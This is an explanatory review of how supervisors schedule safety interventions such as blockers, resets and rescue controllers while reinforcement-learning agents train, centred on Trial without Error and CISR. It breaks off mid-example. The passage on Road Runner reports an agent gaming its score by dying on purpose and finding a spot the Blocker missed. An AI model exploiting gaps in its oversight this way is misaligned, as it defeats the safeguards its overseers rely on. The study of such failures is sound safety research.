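# Scheduling costly safety interventions during agent training when progress is noisy

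## What does the supervisor have to decide?

Many AI systems learn by trial and error, and some of the errors do damage. A robot learning to walk may fall and break a joint, or a car in training may hit something. Intervention scheduling is the problem of choosing when to step in during such training, how, and in what order, when stepping in has drawbacks and nobody can see exactly how much the system has learned. The system in training is the *agent*, and the person or program that steps in is the *supervisor* (often called "student" and "teacher" in papers). An *intervention* is any change the supervisor makes to the agent's training to prevent or correct harmful behaviour.

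In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the real game but easy to recognise. For the first four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic move, the researcher substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The team then paused the game to train a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the researcher's decisions. The Blocker took over, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Under this scheme there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell fifty-fold, to one death every ten thousand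 frames.

Other supervisors reset the agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020), an agent crosses a simulated frozen lake. When it comes too close to open water, the supervisor returns it to where it stood a moment earlier or to the start.

In runs like these, the supervisor has to decide whether to intervene, how, for how long, and what to do next. The type of intervention made a large difference in the Atari games. When Saunders and colleagues kept the penalty but stopped blocking, the agents went on causing catastrophes at a low rate that never reached zero. In Pong, the team traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose what they learned earlier as they learn new things. A trained agent still attempted the forbidden move about 0.012 times per episode, but only 0.003 times once the researchers switched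 off its learning. An agent that forgets needs protection for as long as it keeps learning, so the team never removed the Blocker.

A *safeguard* is an intervention that stays in force for a stretch of training, as the Blocker did. A *training block* is the stretch between two of the supervisor's decisions. A *schedule* is the sequence of interventions that one agent receives, and a *scheduling policy* is the rule that picks the next intervention from what the supervisor has observed so far. The same scheduling policy can produce quite different schedules for slow and quick learners.

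People who supervise without an explicit policy seem to base their interventions on progress. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to steer robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they tended to take over when it stalled. Their corrections improved on the robot's own action in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of cases.

### The agent's problem and the supervisor's

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training by trial and error. At each step, the agent sees the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over an *episode*, which is one attempt from start to finish. The mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states,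 a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each move.

Nothing in an MDP marks an accident as special. A *constrained MDP* adds a second running total, such as the number of falls, and a limit on it:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ collects, $J_C(\pi)$ is the average cost it collects, and $d$ is the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that usually has no accidents and occasionally has several can satisfy it. The limit also applies only to the finished policy. Turchetta and colleagues point out that many solvers break the limit during training, which is when the supervisor acts, even though the policy they end with nearly satisfies it. In their set-up, a safeguard consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for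 where the agent goes when it enters one, so an agent under a safeguard learns in a slightly altered MDP.

The simplest model of the supervisor's own problem is the *bandit*, which takes its name from the slot machine: a repeated choice among options ("arms") whose payoffs one learns only by trying them. The arms are the available interventions. The payoff might be the agent's *learning progress*, meaning the change in its test score from one training block to the next. The supervisor keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each arm pays and, after a trial with payoff $r$, moves it part of the way towards the new result:

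$$Q \leftarrow \alpha r + (1-\alpha)\,Q$$

A larger $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) discounts old payoffs faster, which suits payoffs that drift, as a learning agent's do. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) used this estimate to choose practice tasks for an agent, partly at random so that neglected tasks would be tried again. The standard measure of such methods is *regret*, the payoff lost compared with the best policy in hindsight.

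A training block under a safeguard changes the agent, so the supervisor's current choice affects the results of every later one. The slot machine analogy fails here because a machine's odds don't depend on earlier plays.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the decision-maker has to infer from imperfect observations. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for it from operations research into AI. In training, the hidden state is the agent itself. Turchetta and colleagues take the agent's current policy as the state; Matiisen and colleagues also include the internal state of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the network. The supervisor's actions are the interventions, and its observations are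 test results, such as the average reward over some test episodes or the number of times the agent set off a safeguard. The agent's learning algorithm determines how the hidden state changes from one block to the next. The supervisor's reward is again learning progress. The changes over all the blocks add up to the final score minus the starting score, so a supervisor that maximises total progress is maximising the agent's final measured score.

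Since the supervisor cannot see the state, it carries a *belief*: a probability for each possible state of the agent. After each block it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The supervisor updates the old belief $b$ by predicting how intervention $a$ has probably changed the agent ($T$), then weighting each possible new state $s'$ by the probability of the observed test result $o$ in that state ($O$). Suppose an agent that is ready to do without its safeguard passes a test nine times in ten, an unready one passes three times in ten, and the supervisor initially considers the two equally likely. One pass raises the belief in readiness to 0.75, and a second pass, with no training in between, raises it to 0.9. A failure on the first test would have lowered it to 0.125. Under a *threshold rule*, the supervisor acts once a measure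 or a belief crosses a fixed value.

Solving the full POMDP with reinforcement learning would take many episodes, and each episode for the supervisor is the entire training of an agent. Matiisen and colleagues wanted their supervisor to learn within a single training run, and gave this as their reason for using bandit-style heuristics instead.

### What an intervention costs, and what it costs to do nothing

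The *direct cost* of an intervention is staff time, compute and delay. For human oversight, Saunders and colleagues multiplied the time a person needs per observation (0.8 seconds in Pong) by the number of observations per catastrophic one (166) and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs (120), which gives a little over four hours. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, catastrophic observations became as rare as one in a hundred thousand, and collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) adds fatigue and slow reactions as reasons why constant watching limits training.

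Occasional help takes much less of a supervisor's effort than constant watching. The agents in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) requested their own resets, about one per 25,000 steps, and the requests levelled off as training went on. But counting resets ignores how much they differ in severity. *Leave no Trace* (2017) presents an early method for robots that learn to reset themselves, which treated all manual resets as equally bad. The paper lists this as a limitation, since breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

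*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) records how much time a person spent tending a home-built robot arm that moves a cube from a table to a tray and back. Under a rule that called the person after two failures in a row, they spent 10.4 seconds per successful attempt, compared with 2.3 seconds without the rule. Only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds went to calls that the rule itself caused. Another 7.1 went to cubes knocked out of reach, which happens with or without the rule, and 2.5 went to setting up. The comparison covers five sessions, and the arm's policies were not learning, so it mainly shows how easy it is to attribute a person's time to the wrong cause.

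A safeguard can also slow down learning. On the frozen lake, agents that were sent back to the start after every close call did not explore enough to reach the goal. Agents that were sent back only one step did reach it, but then stopped improving, because the gentle reset let them recover from mistakes in a way that the real task does not. Saunders and colleagues saw no such slowdown. Their blocked agents learned faster than agents that received only penalties. The tasks probably explain the difference. A Pong player can win without ever visiting the bottom of the screen, while the lake has so many hazards that an agent can hardly cross it without setting off the safeguard.

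The supervisor also has to weigh the *harm* that occurs when nobody steps in. Turchetta and colleagues counted on average 1,229 failures per agent in a simulated moon landing without interventions. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, counted about 37,600 falls while a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by an ordinary method. On a physical machine, any of those falls could break hardware or hurt a bystander. Their own method, in which a separate rescue controller takes over when the robot starts to tip, cut the number to 866. Two other methods with the same controller produced more falls than training without rescue, roughly 52,000 and 55,000. The robot also fell while the rescue controller was being trained. Counting those falls against a single training run shrinks the reduction from 43-fold to twofold, though it grows again each time somebody reuses the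 controller.

### Budgets and prices

A supervisor can treat its costs as a budget or as a price. A *budget* is a hard limit, say ten resets and no more. A *price* is a penalty per use: each reset subtracts something from the payoff, and the supervisor may buy as many as are worth it. Telrandhe and Sharma propose an objective that consists entirely of prices:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \big(G_n - \lambda^\top c_n\big)\Big]$$

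$G_n$ is the competence gained from attempt $n$, $c_n$ lists the resources it uses (seconds of robot time, joint movement, calls for help), and $\lambda$ holds the weight of each. They have not yet run a scheduler with this objective on the arm, but they replayed a simple version on their logs. A success took about 50 seconds of robot time and a requested reset took about 8.8 seconds of a person's time. If a second of robot time is worth the same as a second of a person's time, a call for help is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of success by at least 17 percentage points. The estimated gain was negative at all ten decision points in the logs, because a retry straight after a failure succeeded as often as any other attempt. The replayed rule therefore never called for help.

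The supervisor doesn't need to track how many resets it has already used if each one carries a fixed penalty. With a limited budget of resets, using one now leaves one fewer for later, so the supervisor has to guess how the rest of training will go.

One can also turn a limit into a penalty. The usual technique for constrained MDPs raises the penalty's weight while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit. Daneshmand and colleagues gave two standard solvers a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both met it on an easy simulated robot, but on a harder one, one of the solvers settled at 0.96, about nineteen times the limit.

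### How a progress measure goes wrong

All of this depends on a *progress measure*, an estimate of how well or how safely the agent behaves, such as its success rate in test episodes. Any such measure contains *random error*. The robot arm succeeded in 37 of 47 attempts (78.7 percent) under the simpler rule, with a 95 percent interval of 65 to 88 percent. Learning progress is noisier because it is the difference between two such figures and has the errors of both. With 47 test episodes before and after a training block, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about eight points, so a block that truly added five points would look like a loss roughly one time in four. Matiisen and colleagues note that plateaus are also hard to detect in a noisy learning curve. More test episodes reduce random error but take more time.

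Repeating a test does not reduce *bias*, an error that goes in the same direction every time. While a rescue controller is active, the score reflects the actions of both the agent and the rescuer. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched the rescuer off, the agent that had learned on their hardest simulated robot did worse than its training score had suggested. Bias can also make the score too low. Turchetta and colleagues considered testing agents only under a safeguard strict enough to prevent any accident, but this underrates the agent because the safeguard forbids some actions that the real task allows.

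The remaining fault is *error that the agent can learn to exploit*. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level, so its score rises as its behaviour gets worse. An early version of the Blocker prevented these deaths for a long time. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data contained nothing like this position, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Tests in the first few million frames would not have revealed the problem. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of twenty.

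### Where the idea came from

*Curriculum learning* means ordering tasks or examples, usually from easy to hard, so that what the agent learns in one helps it with the next. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, connect it with the older practice of shaping animal behaviour, and date its first uses with artificial learners to the early 1990s, in work on grammar and robot control. Their example is a version of chess for children, which starts with pawns on a small board and adds the other pieces one game at a time. The designer of a curriculum has to rank the tasks by difficulty, decide whether the learner should move on at a set score, at a plateau or after a fixed number of episodes, and mix in old tasks so that the learner does not forget them.

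The same methods can also choose the order of safeguards. A child learning to ride a bicycle gets training wheels, later a parent running alongside, then knee pads, and each change depends on how the child rode under the previous arrangement. Turchetta and colleagues modeled their system on this, and they believe it was the first to learn an order of safeguards. Narvekar and colleagues observe that evaluations of curriculum learning have usually left out the effort of building the curriculum. That omission is harder to excuse with safeguards, because agents will have accidents when a supervisor tries a bad order on them, unless every safeguard is reliable by itself.

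## How can the order of safeguards be learned from one agent to the next?

In 2020, Turchetta and colleagues introduced *Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CISR), a method that learns the order of safeguards by trial and error across many agents. Its supervisor trains a new agent under some scheduling policy, measures how good the agent is at the end, adjusts the policy and starts again with another untrained agent. The bandit-style supervisors of Matiisen and colleagues work with a single agent and a rule that a researcher wrote in advance, so their teaching doesn't improve from one agent to the next.

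CISR uses only safeguards that each prevent accidents unaided, so a bad order should cost the agents learning time and not accidents.

### How a safeguard changes the agent's task

Let $D_i$ be the trigger states of safeguard $i$. Its *reset rule* $T_i$ gives the probability of each state to which it moves the agent, always outside the trigger states. The altered MDP in which the agent learns has these transition probabilities:

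$$P_i(s' \mid s, a) = \begin{cases} T_i(s' \mid s) & \text{if } s \in D_i \\ P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent earns nothing on the step in which the safeguard moves it, and loses nothing either. It could therefore learn to lean on the rescues, which will not be there after training. To prevent this, the supervisor sets two limits, and the agent's problem becomes a constrained MDP:

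$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sum_t r_i\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_i[\text{accidents}] \le \kappa_i, \quad \mathbb{E}_i[\text{visits to trigger states}] \le \tau_i$$

All three averages are per episode, with the safeguard in force. The real task has only one limit, $\kappa$, on the average number of accidents per episode when no safeguard is in force. An episode ends at its first accident, so $\kappa$ is the largest acceptable share of episodes with an accident.

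Nobody tells the agent which states are triggers. It has to learn them from the penalty that its learning algorithm subtracts for each visit.

### Why the agent stays safe

Turchetta and colleagues prove two results about this set-up. One, which they call *eventual safety*, concerns the finished agent. If $\kappa_i + \tau_i \le \kappa$, any policy that respects both limits under safeguard $i$ also respects $\kappa$ once the supervisor removes the safeguard.

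This holds because the environments with and without the safeguard are identical until the agent first enters a trigger state, so the same policy enters one in the same share of episodes in both. That share is at most $\tau_i$, because the average number of visits per episode is at most $\tau_i$. Without the safeguard, each of those episodes can have at most one accident. The other episodes run just as they did in training, so they add at most $\kappa_i$ to the accident rate. For example, if a safeguard allows four rescues and one accident per hundred episodes, a policy that respects both limits will have at most five accidents per hundred episodes without it.

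The argument holds only if accidents end the episode. One of the paper's reviewers asked what happens if some states are unsafe but do not end the episode. An agent could then have several accidents in an episode where the safeguard would have rescued it once, and the sum no longer holds. The argument also applies only to an agent that stays within its limits, and a neural network trained with penalties may only come close to doing so.

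The other result, *safety while learning*, concerns the agent during training. It requires that every unsafe state be a trigger state and that no single move lead from outside the trigger states into an unsafe state. To reach an unsafe state, the agent would then have to enter a safe trigger state first, and the reset rule would put it back outside the trigger states. The agent therefore has no accidents, whatever it does, so neither its skill nor the order of such safeguards affects safety during training.

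This demands a lot of whoever designs the safeguards, who must know which states are one move from danger. Turchetta and colleagues think approximate, local knowledge of the environment is enough, and point to stall prevention and collision avoidance in aircraft as systems that come close to perfect safety. A reviewer was not convinced, and asked how a designer who doesn't know how the environment works could find trigger states that surround every unsafe one. On a frozen lake this is easy because the designer can count tiles to the nearest hole. Sextro and Loos, in *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*, rebuilt the lake experiment and concluded that choosing trigger states is the harder half of the design. They expect it to become a real problem where the state is continuous, changes by itself or is only partly visible.

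### Searching for a scheduling policy

Each agent's training goes as follows:

1. The supervisor puts an untrained agent under the first safeguard in its sequence and trains it for one block.
2. It tests the agent under that same safeguard and records two numbers: the agent's average return (its total reward per episode) and the amount by which its visits to trigger states exceed $\tau_i$.
3. If the return is high enough and the violations are low enough, it moves on to the next safeguard. Otherwise the agent stays where it is for another block.
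4. After the last block, it scores the agent on the real task, without any safeguard, and uses the score to revise the scheduling policy for the next agent.

The agent keeps its network from block to block, and only the internal state of its optimiser starts afresh.

The supervisor is solving a POMDP, so its best policy could depend on everything it has observed about the agent. Turchetta and colleagues used a simpler policy that they could learn from a few dozen agents. It uses only the latest test and may switch safeguards at most $K$ times. It consists of a sequence of $K+1$ safeguards and, for each switch, one threshold for return and one for violations. That makes $(K+1) + 2K = 3K+1$ parameters, or seven on the frozen lake, where they allowed two switches, and four in the moon landing, where they allowed one.

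The supervisor then has a bandit problem in which each arm is a complete setting of those numbers and the payoff is the final score of an agent trained with it. It can never try every arm, so it has to guess how good an untried setting is from the results of similar ones. Turchetta and colleagues used *Bayesian optimisation*, a family of methods for tuning a few numbers when every trial is expensive. Their version, GP-UCB, fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the scores so far. For any setting $x$, the model gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a measure of its uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The supervisor tries the setting with the best optimistic estimate next:

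$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \; \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the search more often try regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. The model also has a noise term, because two agents trained with identical settings will not get identical scores. One agent's unusually high score therefore moves the prediction only part of the way towards that score.

### Soft resets first, hard resets later

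The lake is a ten-by-ten grid of tiles. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and sideways otherwise. It earns 6 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for any other move. Turchetta and colleagues gave the supervisor three safeguards. *Soft reset 1* triggers one tile from open water, and *soft reset 2* triggers two tiles away. Both return the agent to its previous position and allow an average of one trigger per ten episodes ($\tau = 0.1$). The *hard reset* triggers in the same states as soft reset 1, but it sends the agent back to the start and allows no triggers ($\tau = 0$).

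Each agent trained for eleven blocks of 10,000 steps. The supervisor first tried ten random scheduling policies, one agent each, then used GP-UCB to choose twenty more. The researchers trained ten new agents with the best policy from the search and tested them on the lake without safeguards. They ran the search three times with different random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

| Training | Success rate afterwards | Accidents during training, per agent |
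|---|---|---|
| Learned schedule | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0 |
| Soft reset 1 throughout | 0.850 ± 0.011 | 0 |
| Soft reset 2 throughout | 0.827 ± 0.027 | 0 |
| No safeguards | 0.768 ± 0.028 | 3,076 ± 492 |
| Bandit that starts afresh with each agent | 0.574 ± 0.049 | 0 |
| Hard reset throughout | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0 |

The learned schedule starts with a soft reset and later switches to the hard one. Agents trained under the hard reset alone never reached the goal in any of the three runs. The hard reset causes trouble early in training. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, so an agent that has never reached it can learn only from a small penalty for each step. Suppose a beginner triggers the safeguard on one move in five. A trip between opposite corners of the map takes at least 18 moves, and the beginner would make 18 moves in a row without triggering the safeguard in under 2 percent of attempts.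 Its actual path would be far longer because it wanders. Under a soft reset, the same beginner loses one step and carries on, so it eventually reaches the goal by chance.

Once the agent knows the way, a slip towards the water barely sets it back under the soft reset. It therefore has little reason to take a longer route around the holes, and its results plateau at around 85 percent. Under the hard reset, the agent loses the whole crossing after a close call, which makes a close call about as bad for it as an accident. An agent that can already cross the lake still reaches the goal often enough to keep learning, and it learns to stay away from the edge.

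The bandit in the table is the method of Matiisen and colleagues. It had to try out the safeguards again with every new agent, and had only eleven blocks to do it. Its agents did worse than agents with no safeguards, but they were safe throughout, so which is better depends on how much an accident matters.

The soft resets also beat training without safeguards by six to eight percentage points, and the agents had no accidents. The soft resets probably did better because an agent that falls into the water loses the rest of that episode, while an agent moved back one step can keep exploring.

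### Landing on the moon

In the second experiment, the agent steers a simulated spacecraft onto a landing pad. The ground around the pad is rugged and changes with every episode, and the agent cannot sense its height above the ground, so the pad is the only safe place to land. Both safeguards are funnels above the pad. If the craft touches the wall of the funnel, the safeguard stops it, levels it and moves it away. Above the pad, the safeguard acts on tilt and vertical speed.

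The *narrow* funnel has almost vertical walls and the *wide* one has shallow walls. The pad is 0.4 units across on the map's scale. A craft 0.4 units up triggers the narrow safeguard 0.02 units past the edge of the pad, and the wide one only at the edge of the map, 0.8 units out. The narrow funnel helps the agent explore even though it leaves less room, which puzzled one reviewer. It leaves little room for anything except coming down on the pad, so a beginner completes landings and can learn from them, but the agent never sees most of the map. The wide funnel is closer to the real task, but beginners seldom finish an episode under it, so Turchetta and colleagues had to add a limit of 500 steps, with a loss of 100 points for reaching it.

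As on the lake, the learned schedule starts with the safeguard that makes success easy, the narrow funnel, and then switches to the more realistic wide one. The same scheduling policy was also applied, without relearning, to agents with noisy sensors and to agents with a smaller neural network. Each cell below gives the share of successful landings after training, followed by the number of failures per agent during training, again averaged over three searches.

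| Training | Original agents | Noisy sensors | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned schedule | 89.2% / 1.7 | 83.4% / 2.6 | 92.1% / 1.9 |
| Wide funnel throughout | 79.2% / 3.5 | 78.8% / 4.2 | 72.2% / 3.5 |
| Narrow funnel throughout | 72.7% / 0.9 | 63.2% / 1.8 | 81.7% / 1.3 |
| No safeguards | 88.5% / 1,251 | 86.0% / 1,696 | 94.5% / 1,175 |

The learned schedule did not produce better pilots than training without safeguards. The original agents performed equally well either way, and in the other two groups the unprotected agents did slightly better, by a margin not much larger than the measurement error. But the schedule reduced training failures more than 600-fold in every group. The few remaining failures show that the funnels don't fully meet the conditions for safety while learning.

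The finished agents were not safer either. In the run that Turchetta and colleagues report in most detail, the original agents trained with the schedule failed in 10.5 percent of landings once the safeguards were removed, compared with 7.9 percent for agents that never had any. Eventual safety holds for agents that respect their limits, and these agents evidently did not respect them well enough to gain an advantage.

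In the transfer experiment, the noise was in the agent's own position readings, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the pad's width. The supervisor knew the craft's true position and used it for every rescue, as a laboratory might use motion-capture cameras that won't be available after training. The experiment therefore shows that a schedule can suit agents with noisier sensors than those it was learned on, but not how well the switching rule works when the supervisor's measurements of progress are poor. The agents with noisy sensors also received 20 training blocks instead of 15 and a higher ceiling on their penalties, so some adjustment was necessary.

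### The price of a learned schedule

The supervisor trained other agents besides the ten in each row of these tables. On the lake, it trained 30 agents for 110,000 steps each, or 3.3 million steps in total, before it settled on a schedule. A reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper objected that the evaluation leaves out these early agents and asked how the results depend on their number.

In the moon landing, the search needed much more training because the results were noisier. Two agents trained under the same scheduling policy could score very differently, so the researchers trained ten agents with each policy and gave GP-UCB their average score. Averaging cuts the random error to about a third but takes ten times as much training. GP-UCB started from four policies, one for each possible order of the two funnels, and then chose ten more. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps. If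 the four initial policies were also tested on ten agents each, the search for four numbers took 140 agents and 210 million steps.

Whether learning a schedule is worthwhile depends mainly on how many agents will later train with it. Somebody who needs one agent for the lake would do better to use soft reset 1 and accept 85 percent, but spread over a thousand agents, learning the schedule adds 3 percent to the training time of each. Narvekar and colleagues describe the same calculation in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. One team trained a supervisor on half of a set of handwritten digits, then reused it for a new learner on the other half and for a network of a different design. Reusing the schedule for other agents makes the extra training in CISR acceptable. Turchetta and colleagues also suggest learning the schedule in simulation and applying it to physical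 machines, though they did not test this.

The search also causes failures during training. If the 140 agents in the moon landing task failed about as often as agents trained under a single funnel, the search caused between 130 and 490 failures. A single agent trained without safeguards has 1,251, so by this estimate the search prevents more failures than it causes before the first useful agent is finished.

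The training failure counts, however, leave out crashes during testing. The researchers had described a way to test agents safely, under a strict safeguard, but in the experiments they scored every finished agent without protection. To compare the final schedules, they let each agent fly for 200,000 steps. A good pilot needs about 200 steps to land, so each agent would make roughly a thousand landing attempts, and a 10 percent failure rate would mean about a hundred crashes. These crashes do no harm in a simulator, and a search would not need tests that long. With real spacecraft, the tests would probably be the most dangerous part of the procedure, particularly for agents trained under one of the bad schedules. Another reviewer raised a related worry about fairness, because the first few learners have a worse time than the later ones, which could be an ethical problem in a real setting.

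### Would a simple rule have done as well?

The 2020 conference accepted the paper by Turchetta and colleagues with the support of all its reviewers, though each had at least minor concerns. The most searching concern came from a reviewer who wrote that, with only one or two switches, a simple heuristic such as changing safeguards at regular intervals might perform just as well. The researchers responded with a comparison against the bandit. The reviewer welcomed it but still wondered whether a large share of the possible schedules would have worked, which would leave little to learn.

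The small number of possible sequences supports this suspicion. Two funnels and one switch allow four sequences, two of which use the same funnel twice, so the search had to determine whether the narrow funnel should come before or after the wide one, and when to switch. The lake has three safeguards and three places in the sequence, giving 27 combinations, which is still few enough that a person who understood the safeguards could probably have guessed a good one.

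Sextro and Loos ran a test close to the missing one, comparing CISR on the lake with two fixed rules that ignore the agent's progress. One rule always moves the agent back the same number of steps, and the other starts with one step and lengthens the reset as training goes on. Moving the agent back six steps gave a success rate of 0.921, and the lengthening reset gave 0.886. CISR's learned schedule reached only 0.743 in their experiments, less than soft reset 1 alone (0.820). None of the protected agents had an accident in training.

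Sextro and Loos tried nine versions of the constant rule and five of the lengthening one on the same map they used for the comparison. Picking the best of several noisy results makes the winner look better than it is, and trying nine versions also takes more agents. Their learned schedule scored far below the 0.960 of the original experiment, and their unprotected agents also scored lower than the original ones (0.641 against 0.768), which suggests that the two set-ups differed in some way that made the task harder. On a slightly larger map the learned schedule did much better, reaching 0.879. That was nearly level with the lengthening reset at 0.886 and well above soft reset 1 at 0.597, but the constant rule, now eight steps back, still won with 0.929.

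The success of the lengthening reset supports the gentle-to-harsh order that CISR found, but suggests that the supervisor may not have to measure anything to follow it. The constant rule used a reset of six steps throughout, which lies between the soft and hard resets and was not among the options Turchetta and colleagues gave their supervisor. In this test, it did better than a sequence of one safeguard that was too gentle and one that was too harsh. Learning the order may therefore partly make up for a poor choice of safeguards.

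### Restrictions of the method

The supervisor can only arrange the safeguards on a fixed list. It cannot invent a safeguard, move a trigger state or change the length of a reset. The search would quickly become harder as the list grew, and Turchetta and colleagues expect that a larger version would need a measure of similarity between safeguards, so that the result of one could inform the estimate for another. They call their class of scheduling policies "quite simplistic".

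CISR also switches safeguards in only one direction. An agent moves on after a good test, but the supervisor cannot return it to an earlier safeguard if it gets worse. Agents do get worse, as the Pong agents did when they forgot what they had learned about the edge of the screen. In CISR, an agent that forgets remains safe as long as the current safeguard works, but it may spend the rest of its training under a safeguard that is too hard for it.

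The limit $\tau_i$ discourages the agent from relying on rescues, but the supervisor is scored only on the finished agent's return, with no penalty for the number of rescues during training. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a reset takes one line of code. If a person has to reset the robot by hand, the best schedule may well be different, and penalizing the supervisor for interventions also changes the search for that schedule.

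Turchetta and colleagues stress that the supervisor doesn't need to know how to perform the task or what the agent's reward is, because it can judge progress by its own standard. A reviewer replied that in the experiments the supervisor does use the agent's expected return, both to decide when to switch and to score schedules. That return is readily available in the simulated tasks. Where it isn't, someone has to build a measure of progress first.

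All the evidence comes from two small simulated worlds. Several reviewers asked for more, and one named autonomous driving, the paper's opening example.

### What later work took up

Some researchers have studied how to learn from one agent to the next, mostly without considering safety. *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes a supervisor that uses a record of earlier agents' training to choose tasks for a new agent, whose body and learning algorithm it may never have encountered. The supervisor treats each agent as a black box and cannot reset it to an earlier stage of training, which is closer to the situation with physical robots. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) replaces the short list of thresholds with a supervisor that is itself a reinforcement learner. It observes a general description of the agent's behaviour and is rewarded for the agent's relative improvement. The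 same supervisor can choose practice tasks for one kind of learner or adjust the size of the learning steps for another, depending on which actions the designer allows.

Work on safety has mostly returned to supervisors that adapt within a single run. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) adjust the agent's limit on accidents during training, using simple feedback rules that need no earlier agents. They reasonably recommend their approach for a new task about which little is known, and CISR's when a scheduling policy can carry over from another task. They do not reset their agents, but suggest adding CISR-style resets as an improvement.

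Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, criticize CISR for training several extra agents for the sake of one. They also consider its notion of safety too narrow, because it counts only unrecoverable states as unsafe, while many real tasks involve small costs that are tolerable up to a point. Their own supervisor moves an agent through a fixed series of increasingly difficult mazes and lets it advance after a set number of successful stretches of training with acceptable cost.

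In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) remove the rescues, so the supervisor can choose the agent's tasks but cannot intervene during them. It starts with tasks in which the agent does little harm, then favors those in which the agent earns a high reward, and finally moves toward the tasks the designer cares about. This method needs no hand-built safeguards, but it also lacks the guarantee that came with them.

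Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, require the limit to hold in every episode, whereas CISR limits averages over episodes. Their supervisor tightens the limit as far as the agent's current performance allows. They tested this on agents that include language models.

Other recent work keeps a rescuer but does not search across agents for a schedule. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), an already trained controller takes over from the agent when necessary, and does so less often as the agent's recent safety record improves. Daneshmand and colleagues fix the shape of the schedule for their robot's rescue controller before training starts. Both methods avoid training a class of agents to find the schedule, but the supervisor can then rely only on a rule of thumb and information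 about the current agent.

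## Can a schedule be learned while a single agent trains?

CISR used 30 agents to find a schedule for the frozen lake task and up to 140 for the moon landing task. Training a large language model 140 times to find the best order for a few interventions is impractical. In a large run, the supervisor has to learn from the one agent it is supervising, and early enough to help that agent.

In most work on this problem, the supervisor chooses which practice tasks the agent trains on next. A bad choice wastes computing time but hurts nobody, so the supervisor can explore with little risk. The methods below rely on this.

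### Following the slope of the learning curve

In 2017, two groups treated the choice of practice tasks as a bandit problem with one arm per task. Matiisen and colleagues defined the payoff as the change in the agent's score on a task since it last practised that task.

They described two versions of the supervisor's POMDP. In the *simple* version, meant for reinforcement learning, the supervisor picks one task at a time and observes only the score on that task. In the *batch* version, meant for supervised learning, it picks a mixture of tasks, observes the scores on all of them and receives the sum of the changes in those scores as its reward. Testing every task is practical when a test is a set of labelled examples, but much less so when it means running episodes in a simulator.

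The supervisor's reward for a task is high while the agent is learning it, and low when the agent has mastered it or still finds it too hard. The supervisor therefore tends to move from easy tasks to hard ones without a ranking of difficulty. But when the agent forgets an old task and its score falls, the reward turns negative, and a supervisor that picks the highest reward will avoid the task the agent most needs to practice. Matiisen and colleagues therefore compared the absolute values of the estimated rewards, so that a task gets as much practice when its score is falling steeply as when it is rising steeply.

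Their simplest method, the Online algorithm, updates a task's payoff estimate by giving the new payoff a weight of 0.1 and the old estimate a weight of 0.9. The supervisor picks a task at random one time in ten. These settings come from their experiments, but the scores in this example are invented. The three tasks have payoff estimates of 0 for A (long mastered), 0.03 for B and 0.01 for C.

1. The supervisor picks B, which has the largest estimate.
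2. The agent trains on B, and its score there rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The payoff is +0.05.
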